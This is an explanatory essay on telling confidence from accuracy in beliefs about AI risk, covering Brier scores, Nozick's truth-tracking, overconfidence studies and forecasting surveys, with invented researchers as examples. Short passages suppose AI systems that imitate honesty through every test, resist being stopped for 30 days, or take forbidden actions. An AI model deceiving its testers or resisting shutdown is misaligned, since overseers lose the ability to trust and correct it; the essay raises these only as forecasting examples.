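# How a researcher can tell confidence from accuracy in beliefs about AI risk

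## How being sure differs from tracking the truth

Confidence, which philosophers also call credence, is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0% to 100%. Accuracy is how well those probabilities fit the facts. People can be very confident in mistaken views, and sometimes they are hesitant about views they have good grounds for. Weather forecasters, psychologists and philosophers have developed ways to measure or describe the gap between confidence and accuracy. These methods matter most where people hold strong opinions and seldom find out who was right.

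AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse, accident or systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and is also the name of the research field that works on this. Some researchers are certain that catastrophe is coming unless AI development changes course, and others are equally certain that the worry is unfounded. They cannot all be right, so certainty alone is a poor guide to which view fits the facts.

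### Feelings, numbers and records

The feeling of sureness is the sense that a question is settled. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) models a similar feeling, a student's gut feeling about an exam score after taking the exam but before seeing the result. In the model, the gut feeling equals the true score plus a random error. The best estimate therefore lies between the score the student expected beforehand and the score the gut feeling suggests, and the noisier the gut feeling, the closer the estimate should stay to the earlier expectation. Suppose the student expected 5 out of 10 and comes out feeling like they got a 9. If the error varies about as much as the scores do, the best estimate is 7. The feeling is evidence, but it needs to be discounted, and nobody can work out by how much from the strength of the feeling.

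A researcher's stated probability may not match how sure they feel. They might feel quite certain but say "70%" out of modesty, or feel torn but say "95%" because colleagues expect a firm answer. The number is still useful because other people can check it later.

Checking shows two further properties, which belong to a collection of probabilities and not to any mood. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, define both. Calibration is a match between stated probabilities and how often the claims come true: of all the claims that a calibrated person puts at 80%, about 80% turn out true. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. (Forecasters often call discrimination "resolution", which is confusing, because they also use that word for the settling of a question.)

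A person can be well calibrated without being very accurate, or the reverse. The Alignment Forum's *Calibration* describes someone who picks between two options, is right 60% of the time and is always exactly 60% confident. That person is perfectly calibrated but barely more accurate than a coin flip. Someone who is 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but is still the better person to ask for an answer.

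### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines calibration and discrimination in a single number. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Merkle and Hartman use a version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all of these figures.

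Exaggeration does not pay under this rule. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected cost is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. *Accuracy and Calibration*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that every legitimate measure of the accuracy of probabilities comes from a rule of this type.

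The same formula also shows what the score is made of. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. For each group, let q be the stated number and p the share of claims that came true; the formula then gives the group's average cost exactly. Averaging the first term over the groups, with larger groups counting for more, gives the calibration error. Averaging the second term gives the spread of outcomes that remains inside the groups. That remainder equals the spread in the whole set, b(1 − b), where b is the share of all claims that came true, minus the average squared distance between each group's share and b. The distance is the measure of discrimination, since it is large when the forecaster has sorted likely events from unlikely ones. So:

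Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate variance

where base-rate variance is b(1 − b). Allan Murphy published this split in 1973, and Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, describes it as a standard method in forecast verification.

Two hypothetical researchers each give probabilities for the same 20 AI events, half of which happen. Researcher A says 50% every time. Researcher B says 90% for ten events, of which eight happen, and 10% for the other ten, of which two happen. B's calibration error is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 in the 90% group and the same in the 10% group. B's discrimination is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. The table adds two more hypothetical researchers. One sorts the events exactly as B did but says 80% and 20%. The other says 90% and 10% but assigns the numbers at random, so that half the events in each group happen.

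| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Researcher B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B's sorting, stated as 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B's numbers, assigned at random | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

B is overconfident but knows more than A. Overconfidence worsens B's score by 0.01, and B can correct this by saying 80% when inclined to say 90%. No similar correction would help A, because replacing "50%" with another number would not separate the events that happened from those that did not. The colleague in the last row is the one to worry about. On the day of the forecasts, that person gives answers exactly as bold as B's and may feel just as sure, so a researcher can tell the two apart only by the outcomes.

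A scored record like B's is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own judgment is rather than about the subject. It gives B a reason to state less extreme numbers, even though it contains no facts about where AI is heading.

The split depends on how the questions are worded, which is a problem for mixed sets of questions. Suppose someone rewords the ten questions that B put at 10%, from "will this happen?" to "will this fail to happen?". B now says 90% to all 20 questions, and 16 of the 20 claims are true. B's Brier score is still 0.17, but the base-rate variance is now 0.16 and B's discrimination is zero. A, who still says 50% to everything, has gone from perfect calibration to a calibration error of 0.09. Merkle and Hartman raise this problem for a US government tournament whose hundreds of questions ranged from elections to disease counts, where it is arbitrary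 which outcome counts as "yes". They propose averaging the components over the possible ways of labeling the outcomes. For one person with a small record, it is safer to compare their total score with someone else's on the same questions, and by that measure B beats A under either wording.

### Why one belief cannot be calibrated

*How should we measure accuracy in epistemology?* (2014) formally defines a person as perfectly calibrated if, for every probability x they use, the share of true claims among those they assign x equals x. Calibration is a property of sets of beliefs, so it shouldn't be used to judge a single one. Someone who assigns 10% to only one claim, that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, fails the definition whether or not the catastrophe happens, because the share of true claims must be either 0 or 1. They would also fail with any other probability strictly between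 0% and 100%.

Forecasters can check their calibration by pooling many questions. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. A superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of them happened. The Cosmos Institute sees no comparable set for P(doom), a person's probability that AI brings about a catastrophe. The forum essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that on ordinary questions, people who start with different assumptions reach similar probabilities as data accumulate, but that with no past catastrophes to separate the rival models, the estimates continue to depend on the starting assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI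 existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not rely on such numbers. Some forecasters dispute that, but P(doom) estimates still can't be checked for calibration in this way.

The Brier score can be applied to a single probability, but only once the outcome is known. If the century ends without catastrophe, a person who said 5% will score 0.0025 and a person who said 30% will score 0.09, but that one result would hardly show who had judged better. If the catastrophe happens, the score will come too late to be useful. A researcher who wants to examine this belief today needs a different test.

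### Tracking the truth

One such test concerns how the belief depends on the facts. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged text from the philosopher's 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, builds a theory of knowledge on that dependence. A person who knows a claim believes it, and the claim is true, but two further conditions must hold:

- If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
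- If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth. Philosophers call the condition about falsehood sensitivity, and the condition about truth adherence.

Two of Nozick's cases show that a true belief held for good reasons can still fail to track the truth. In the first, a man has strong evidence that a colleague in his office owns a Ford, and infers that somebody in the office owns one. The colleague does not, but a stranger in the office does. The man's belief is true and reasonable, but it is not sensitive, because he would have held it even if nobody there had owned a Ford. In the second, which Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers truthfully report a dictator's death and then all falsely deny it. One citizen misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. That belief fails adherence, because the citizen would have given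 it up after reading the denials.

Both failures occur in beliefs about AI risk. A researcher may believe that AI will escape human control because everyone at work believes it, and would still believe it if control were easy. Another may dismiss the idea because colleagues laugh at it, and would do so even if control were impossible. Neither belief is sensitive, whichever of them is true. A researcher's trust in a safety technique lacks adherence if it is correct but survives only because they never came across a persuasive but mistaken critique.

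How a person came to the belief also matters. Nozick describes a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Yet she clearly knows that he is well. Nozick therefore considers only what she would believe using the same method, which is looking at him. If she had looked at him when he was ill, she would not have believed he was well. A researcher who applies the test should likewise ask what the same reading or experiment would have led them to believe if the claim had been false.

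"If the claim were false" is a vague instruction, though, since a claim can be false in many ways. The usual reading is to imagine the world most like ours in which it is false. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, objects that likeness is the wrong guide. Imagine looking at a tree. A freak cosmic ray could vaporize it and then sit in its place, looking just like a tree. Physically that world differs from ours only slightly, whereas a world where landscapers cut the tree down and haul it away differs a good deal. But it is the landscapers that bear on whether you know the tree is there, because they are something you might actually run into. Roush therefore replaces the imagined worlds with conditional probabilities:

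- P(the person does not believe the claim, given that it is false) is greater than s.
- P(the person believes the claim, given that it is true) is greater than t.

Every way the claim could be false now counts in proportion to its probability. The thresholds s and t are both high, but exactly how high depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for the person judging. Someone who fears false alarms will require a higher s for a belief in danger, and someone who fears missing a warning will require a higher t. This difference in standards may explain part of the disagreement between alarmed and dismissive researchers.

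The probabilistic version also shows how much one person's belief should change someone else's. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the observation is that a certain researcher believes the claim. If she would believe it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, the ratio is 3, and an outsider who began at 50% and learned only of her belief should move to 75%. If she would believe it with probability 0.9 in either case, the ratio is 1 and the outsider should stay at 50%, however sure she sounds. The ratio measures for a single belief roughly what discrimination measures over a long record. It can also be calculated for pieces of evidence.

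### The trouble with sensitivity, and its rival

The main objection to sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge is that it conflicts with closure, the principle that if you know one thing, and believe a second because you see that it follows from the first, you know the second too. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* describes a well-known case from Fred Dretske. You look into the zebra paddock at a zoo and believe you see a zebra. Your belief is sensitive because if the animal were not a zebra, it would be, say, a rhino, and you would notice. If the animal is a zebra, it follows that it is not a cleverly disguised mule. But your belief that it is not a disguised mule is not sensitive, since such a mule would look exactly the same. A sensitivity requirement therefore implies that you know the animal is a zebra but don't know that it is not a disguised mule, which many philosophers find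 absurd.

Tests of AI models produce the same pattern. A tester who watches a model answer honestly through hundreds of trials may have a sensitive belief that the model is honest, because an ordinary dishonest model would have slipped somewhere. The tester's belief that the model is not a perfect imitator of honesty is not sensitive, because a perfect imitator would have passed every trial. The opposite belief is not sensitive either, because someone convinced that the model is a perfect imitator would read each honest answer as successful concealment even if the model were honest. Trials cannot support either side of a claim like this, so any confidence must come from background knowledge, just as a zoo visitor relies on knowing that reputable zoos do not paint mules.

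Roush first answered the objection by making tracking sufficient but not necessary for knowledge, and by adding a clause under which people also know what they deduce from things they know. Roush later argued that probabilistic tracking yields the benefits of closure without the added clause. Nozick's original theory also faces thirteen new counterexamples, which Barrington presents in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*.

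Many philosophers have moved to a rival condition, safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* reports Ernest Sosa's version, which requires that if the person were to believe the claim, it would be true. This is the contrapositive of sensitivity, but the two are not equivalent, because a conditional about what would happen can be true when its contrapositive is false. Suppose Boris stayed away from a party to avoid Olga, who went. It can be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too. Timothy Williamson and Sosa allow no false belief in any nearby possibility, while Duncan Pritchard tolerates a few in the less near ones. Safety preserves closure in the zebra case as long as disguised mules are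 a remote possibility.

Despite that advantage, a belief counts as safe on any grounds, even an astrologer's word, as Alspector-Kelly points out, if the possibility in which it is false is remote enough. This makes safety close to useless as a check on one's own views about AI, because researchers disagree about how near the catastrophic possibilities are. A person who thinks them remote will count their own dismissal of the risk as safe without examining their reasons for it, and a person who thinks non-catastrophic outcomes are remote can excuse their own alarm in the same way. Sensitivity is flawed as a definition of knowledge, but checking for it at least makes a person consider what they would believe if they were wrong.

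### What "overconfident" means

People use the word "overconfident" for several different failings. Moore and Healy distinguish three and illustrate them with a quiz. A student who thinks she got five of ten answers right, when she got three, has overestimated her performance. A student who thinks she had the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too certain of what one knows, as when someone gives ranges that are too narrow or probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Researcher B, who says 90% where 80% would fit, is overprecise.

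Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but also believe that others did better. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves a 6% chance on average of beating a fellow student in a quiz on Amazonian plants. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. Much of this happens because people's gut feeling about how they did is noisy. When they do worse than they expected, they estimate their own score as closer to that expectation than it was, and others' scores as closer still, because they know less about others. Forecasting the course of AI is a hard task, so a researcher who feels less expert than their colleagues may still overrate their own accuracy.

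Overprecision is the most persistent of these errors. Psychologists ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time, and *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, reports rates as low as 50%. Asking the question differently reduces the error without making people too cautious. It is less clear whether the same people are overconfident in every domain. Li (2024) found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks as different as predicting baseball games and guessing people's weights, but that overprecision might be, depending on how it is measured. A poor result on a trivia quiz is therefore weak evidence about a person's judgment of AI.

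The forecaster Eli Lifland has warned that people also call a forecast "overconfident" when they just think it is wrong. In Lifland's example, a person gives a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) will arrive by 2030, and a critic calls this overconfident because the right number is 10%. The critic's number is the more extreme of the two. Any forecast spread over future dates must also give a low probability to some stretch of years, so a critic can always find a part of it to call too certain. These two people have an ordinary disagreement, and calling the forecast overconfident doesn't help settle it. They would make more progress by looking for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger question, such as whether present training methods can produce artificial general intelligence without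 a new idea.

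## Writing a belief about AI risk in a form that can be tested

People who feel sure about AI risk often cannot say what would show they were wrong. "We will lose control of AI" gives no date, and "control" is so vague that two people who disagree could watch the same events and both conclude they were right. To test a belief like this, a researcher first has to restate it as claims that could turn out false, and then check whether they can give those claims a steady probability.

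Ruth and Martin are invented researchers, used here as an example. Ruth is 90% sure that current training methods will not keep highly capable AI under human control. Martin is 99% sure that they will. Neither has written the belief down in more detail than that.

### From a conviction to a claim

Ruth and Martin start with the terms and quickly agree on two. They define "current training methods" as training a model to predict text and then adjusting it by rewarding behavior that people, other models or automatic tests rate highly. They define "highly capable AI" as a system that can complete a month-long software or research project alone and do it as well as a skilled professional would.

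Ruth and Martin take longer to define "control". Ruth first counts every case in which a system keeps acting after its developer has tried to stop it. Martin replies that he would put the probability of that at 40% himself, because he expects plenty of brief malfunctions. He had meant that the developer always regains control of the system, so part of their disagreement was about what the word meant. They agree to count only cases that last more than 30 days, and find that they still disagree.

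Then they need a date. Without one, nothing could prove Ruth wrong or Martin right, because the loss of control might always be a year away. Ruth realizes that her 90% is for a loss of control by the end of 2040, and that she would give only 40% to one by the end of 2030, so they choose 2040. They also agree to cancel the question if nobody builds highly capable AI or if developers switch to other methods, because Martin would then win without anyone having learned whether current methods work.

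Last, they name the judges. Each picks one person, those two pick a third, and the majority will decide in January 2041 from public records. The claim now reads:

*Suppose that by the end of 2035 a developer puts into use a highly capable AI system trained with current methods. By December 31, 2040, at least one such system will have gone on acting against its developer's orders for 30 days after the developer began trying to stop it.*

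Ruth puts this at 90% and Martin at 1%.

The claim covers only part of what Ruth believes. She may also fear that people will gradually hand decisions to AI until nobody can take them back. That could happen without any developer ever giving an order to stop, and the judges would then rule against her even though what she feared had happened. She should write a second claim for that fear, with its own probability, because stretching the first to cover it would make it vague again.

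### Forecasts that fall due sooner

Neither of them wants to wait until 2041, so they look for claims that will be settled within about a year and to which they assign different probabilities. Such claims are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and specialists predict both long-term risks and short-term events. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 interview, the economist Ezra Karger says that the third of forecasters most worried about AI and the third least worried gave nearly the same median forecasts on the short-term questions.

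In the tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters were not far apart on what AI would be able to do. The specialists expected an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. They disagreed much more about whether regulators would step in and whether progress would lead to harm. Ruth and Martin would therefore probably give similar forecasts for the size of next year's largest training run, but their forecasts about control might differ.

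One way to find testable forecasts is to work backward from the distant claim. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this on AI risk with what it calls conditional trees, in which experts look for earlier events that would change their probability of a later outcome. Ruth and Martin each ask what they would be surprised to see by the end of 2027 if they were right, and keep three forecasts.

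| Forecast, due December 31, 2027 | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| One of three named companies reports that an AI system in ordinary use kept acting for 24 hours after staff tried to stop it | 30% | 2% |
| On a fixed set of tests, a named outside evaluator finds that one company's newest model takes forbidden actions less than half as often as its present model | 25% | 80% |
| In a public trial, researchers train harmful habits into ten models, and current safety training removes the habit from at least eight | 15% | 70% |

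A weakness of the forecast about company reports is that it comes true only if an incident happens and the company admits it. If Ruth thinks companies would hide most incidents, a year without reports should barely change her belief, and she needs to write that down now. If she thinks of this explanation only after such a year, it will look like an excuse, and she won't be able to tell whether it is one.

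### When the judges become part of the question

Naming a judge makes a claim easier to settle, but it can also change what people are forecasting. For example, in June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress.

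The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the error, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out its consequences.

Let r be a person's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share who would choose it even if it were not. The share this person should expect is

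r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose, adapting titotal's numbers slightly, that someone gives rapid progress a 23% probability. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it if progress is slower. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 35%, well above the person's own probability of rapid progress. The institute scores answers by squared error, so 35% is the person's best answer. If it scored them by absolute distance from the actual share, the best answer would be 20%.

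The same answer can reflect very different probabilities. Someone who answers 23% with those same expectations of the panel must think rapid progress about 5% likely, while someone who gives the same answer but expects 5% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly must think it about 23% likely. The survey did not ask for these expectations, a and b, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the answers. Some panelists probably answered the simpler question anyway, and one of them, a superforecaster, has admitted doing so.

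The institute corrected its report and its announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about the panel's votes because they can be counted, whereas a direct question about "rapid progress" can't be scored if people in 2030 disagree about whether it happened. Karger, who works with the institute, added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, and that the criticism had no large effect on the results. Titotal accepted much of this and noted that the item was only one of 18, but proposed asking for the plain probability as well as for something that can be scored. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of economists and other groups, used the same scenarios and collected probabilities.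 Its respondents still had to judge which scenario an expert panel would pick, so their answers also mix a view about AI with a view about the panel.

Ruth and Martin have the same problem with their own judges. Suppose both think the judges would recognize a real loss of control 90% of the time and would wrongly declare one 5% of the time. Ruth's probability of a "yes" verdict is then about 82%, not far below her 90% for the event itself. Martin's is about 6%, compared with 1% for the event, and about 5 of those 6 percentage points come from mistaken verdicts. The judges' mistakes matter more the closer a belief is to certainty, so a very confident person has the most reason to write down separate probabilities for the event and the verdict.

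### The same question in other words

A researcher can state a claim clearly and still attach an arbitrary number to it. One way to check is to answer a reworded version of the question a few days later and see whether the two answers are consistent. Surveys suggest that the answers will often be inconsistent.

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues the year before, about 15% of those it reached (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when this would be true of every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2047, but reached 50% for all occupations only by 2116.

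If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, the date for automating every occupation cannot be later than the date for every task. Some people dispute that premise, since holding down a job may take more than doing each of its tasks. But "every task" covers so much that it is hard to see what else would take another 69 years to automate. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two versions of the question, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The 2022 survey also had a gap, with dates of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

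The same survey contains a smaller inconsistency about risk. Researchers who estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, gave a median of 5%. Those who estimated the chance of the same outcome through human inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. Failure of control is only one way for AI to cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome as a whole. The averages, 16.2% and 19.4%, are closer together, but the second is still higher. People may judge an outcome more likely when the question names a vivid cause. If so, Ruth should be careful, because she thinks about failures of control so often.

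AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Those results were still to come when Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered criticisms of its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace accepts that experts' answers often change with a question's wording, and lists this among the survey's main limitations.

A much larger effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public. In results published in 2023, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin flip, the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president. It then asked them to answer by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For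 extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

This result does not show that rewording can move every forecast this far. A researcher at the institute has replied that it reflects the trouble people have in expressing very small probabilities, rather than framing in general. The reply seems fair, because the follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, and many of the examples were very small probabilities. Nobody has shown that a similar change would turn a considered 50% into one in a million.

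Grace doubts that we can infer much about AI researchers from the result. People who meant 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who have not, which would be odd if a little reflection were enough to shrink the estimates. These are reasons to believe that the researchers meant roughly what they wrote, but they do not show which of the public's two answers was better. The most likely explanation for the two answers may be that most people had no number in mind, only a feeling that extinction was improbable.

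Martin's estimate is 1%, and *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that for probabilities below 1%, expected frequencies may be more useful than percentages with decimals. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because readers can mistake a larger X for a larger risk. It recommends writing the figure in more than one format, so Martin writes "1%, or 10 in 1,000" and checks whether he still agrees with it.

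A week later, with a list of familiar small risks in front of him, he lowers his estimate from 1% to 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. The change is less than one percentage point and would hardly affect his Brier score, but the new estimate is 20 times smaller. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger explains when absolute and relative differences matter. Someone who multiplies the probability by the damage a catastrophe would do will also get a result 20 times smaller. Someone who only wants to know whether the risk is below 5% can ignore the change.

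Ruth tries the opposite wording. She estimates a 25% chance that developers will always regain control within 30 days, up to the end of 2040. This implies a 75% probability of losing control, but her earlier answer was 90%. At least one of these two figures must be 7.5 points or more away from whatever probability her evidence supports.

Survey researchers use similar checks. Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's probabilities for the three scenarios added up to 100% and whether their forecasts for each scenario were compatible with their overall forecasts. They let people revise answers that failed. The revisions made little difference to the group results, but this shouldn't reassure one person working alone, whose errors aren't offset by other people's.

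### The same question weeks later

In the other check, the researcher answers the same question twice, with the wording unchanged. They write down a probability and the date, wait at least three weeks, and answer again without looking at the first answer. Then they compare the two answers and average them.

The idea comes from psychological research on the "crowd within". Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, had 428 people guess the answers to eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Some guessed again immediately, and others three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person. A second guess three weeks later gave about a third, presumably because people had forgotten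 their first guess and had to work the answer out again.

For probabilities, part of the benefit of averaging is arithmetic. Suppose that in December Ruth put the chance that the outside evaluator will find a large improvement at 25%, and in January she puts it at 45%. The average is 35%. Whether or not the evaluator finds a large improvement, the Brier score of the average will be better than the mean of the two separate scores by the square of half the gap between the forecasts, here 0.01. One of the two forecasts will still score better than the average, but Ruth doesn't know which.

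Averaging only removes errors that change from one occasion to the next. If the people around Ruth have pushed all her estimates up by 20 points, both answers and their average will contain that error. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) studied 1.2 million guesses from three competitions and found that the average of many guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people. Ruth would therefore gain more from a colleague's independent estimate than from waiting another month.

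Averaging also doesn't resolve the gap between percentages and odds, because the result depends on the averaging method, and that choice is as arbitrary as the choice of wording. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%. An average that treats each tenfold change as an equal step, which is just as reasonable for such small numbers, is about 1 in 17,000.

The retest fails if people remember their first answers. Ruth has told so many colleagues "90%" that asking her again in January would only test her memory. Her short-term forecasts are better for a retest because she will have forgotten the exact numbers. She should also note any relevant news before she answers again. If the evaluator published encouraging results over the holidays, moving from 25% to 45% may be a sensible response to evidence. If there was no relevant news, the change means she has no settled number, however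 sure she felt each time.

A steady answer is hard to interpret. The median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gave a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for automating every task moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. The researchers may have already allowed for faster progress, or they may write 5% out of habit when they think a disaster is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

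## Checking whether study and experience improved accuracy or only confidence

When a colleague asks why they are so sure, Ruth and Martin both point to what they have learned. Ruth has read about failures of AI control for two years, and in that time her probability has risen from 60% to 90%. Martin has built and tested AI models for five years and has always been able to switch them off. This experience has certainly made them surer and may have made them more accurate, but in several experiments people became much more confident than what they had learned justified.

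### More facts about the same case

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp published the classic experiment in 1965. He gave 32 clinical psychologists and psychology students the life story of a real patient in four installments. The first was a few lines about the man's circumstances, and the later ones covered his childhood, his education, and his army service and life since. After each installment, the participants answered the same 25 questions about the patient's personality and behavior, each with five options, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

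| After installment | Average confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 26% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% |
| 3 | 46% | 28% |
| 4 | 53% | 28% |

Random guessing would get 20% of the questions right. By the end, the judges expected to be right almost twice as often as they were. The study covered only one patient, so it can't show that case histories are useless in general. Perhaps this man's history contained little that was relevant to the questions. If so, the judges didn't notice, and they grew more confident with each installment.

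*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) separates learning facts about the case from gaining knowledge of the field, which Oskamp's design does not. In the experiment, 86 American undergraduates each diagnosed six invented patients. They saw each patient's symptoms in three batches, and after each batch they chose among four illnesses and stated their confidence. A third of the students had no preparation, a third studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and the rest kept the sheet in front of them throughout.

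After the last batch, confidence exceeded accuracy by 23 percentage points among the unprepared students, by 37 points among those who had studied for five minutes, and by only 3 points among those who kept the sheet. In a second round the students could stop whenever they liked. Those who had studied briefly, the most overconfident group, asked for the second batch of symptoms in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups.

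In the first round, the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the three batches, was 16 points larger after brief study than after none. About 9 of those points arose because the briefly prepared students got fewer diagnoses right. In the second round, the groups were about equally accurate, but the gap was still 12 points larger after brief study.

Oskamp's pattern did not clearly reappear. Across all the students, the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 15 points after the first batch to 21 after the third, but that rise could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also cite an older study by Lewis Goldberg as evidence that overconfidence tends to fall as people gain expertise. These results don't show that reading makes people worse judges, and the students who could look things up were the best calibrated of all. The risk of overconfidence seems greatest for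 someone who skims a report and argues from memory days later.

### Explaining how a thing works

People also overrate how well they understand things they have known about for years. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. They first taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, participants wrote out the mechanism step by step, explaining how each step caused the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

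People rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain how things work. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures like cooking pasta, or facts like the names of capital cities. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts.

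One reason may be that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works when they want to know which button to press, not how it uses short-range radio waves. Similarly, a researcher who knows that safety training makes a model refuse dangerous requests may feel they know how the training changes the model. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy paper, argues that scientists may be prone to the same illusion about their own explanations. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may count whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI as their own knowledge, which would strengthen the illusion as answers become easier to get.

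It is less clear that explaining a mechanism changes what people believe. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes a study in which Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how political policies worked. Afterward, these people felt they understood the policies less and took more moderate positions, whereas people who only listed reasons for their positions did not become more moderate. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to replicate the study in 2021, explaining again lowered people's sense of understanding but did not make their positions less extreme. A researcher can therefore expect the exercise to expose gaps in their understanding, but it may not change their confidence in the conclusion.

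### Half of the facts

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 Americans read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay where it was. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the three arguments for one side only.

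People who had read half the arguments felt as well informed and as competent to decide as those who had read all of them. They were also more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a scale from 0 to 100), although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read. Among people who saw both sides, 55% favored merging. Seeing only the arguments for merging raised that share by 33 percentage points, and seeing only the arguments for staying lowered it by 32.

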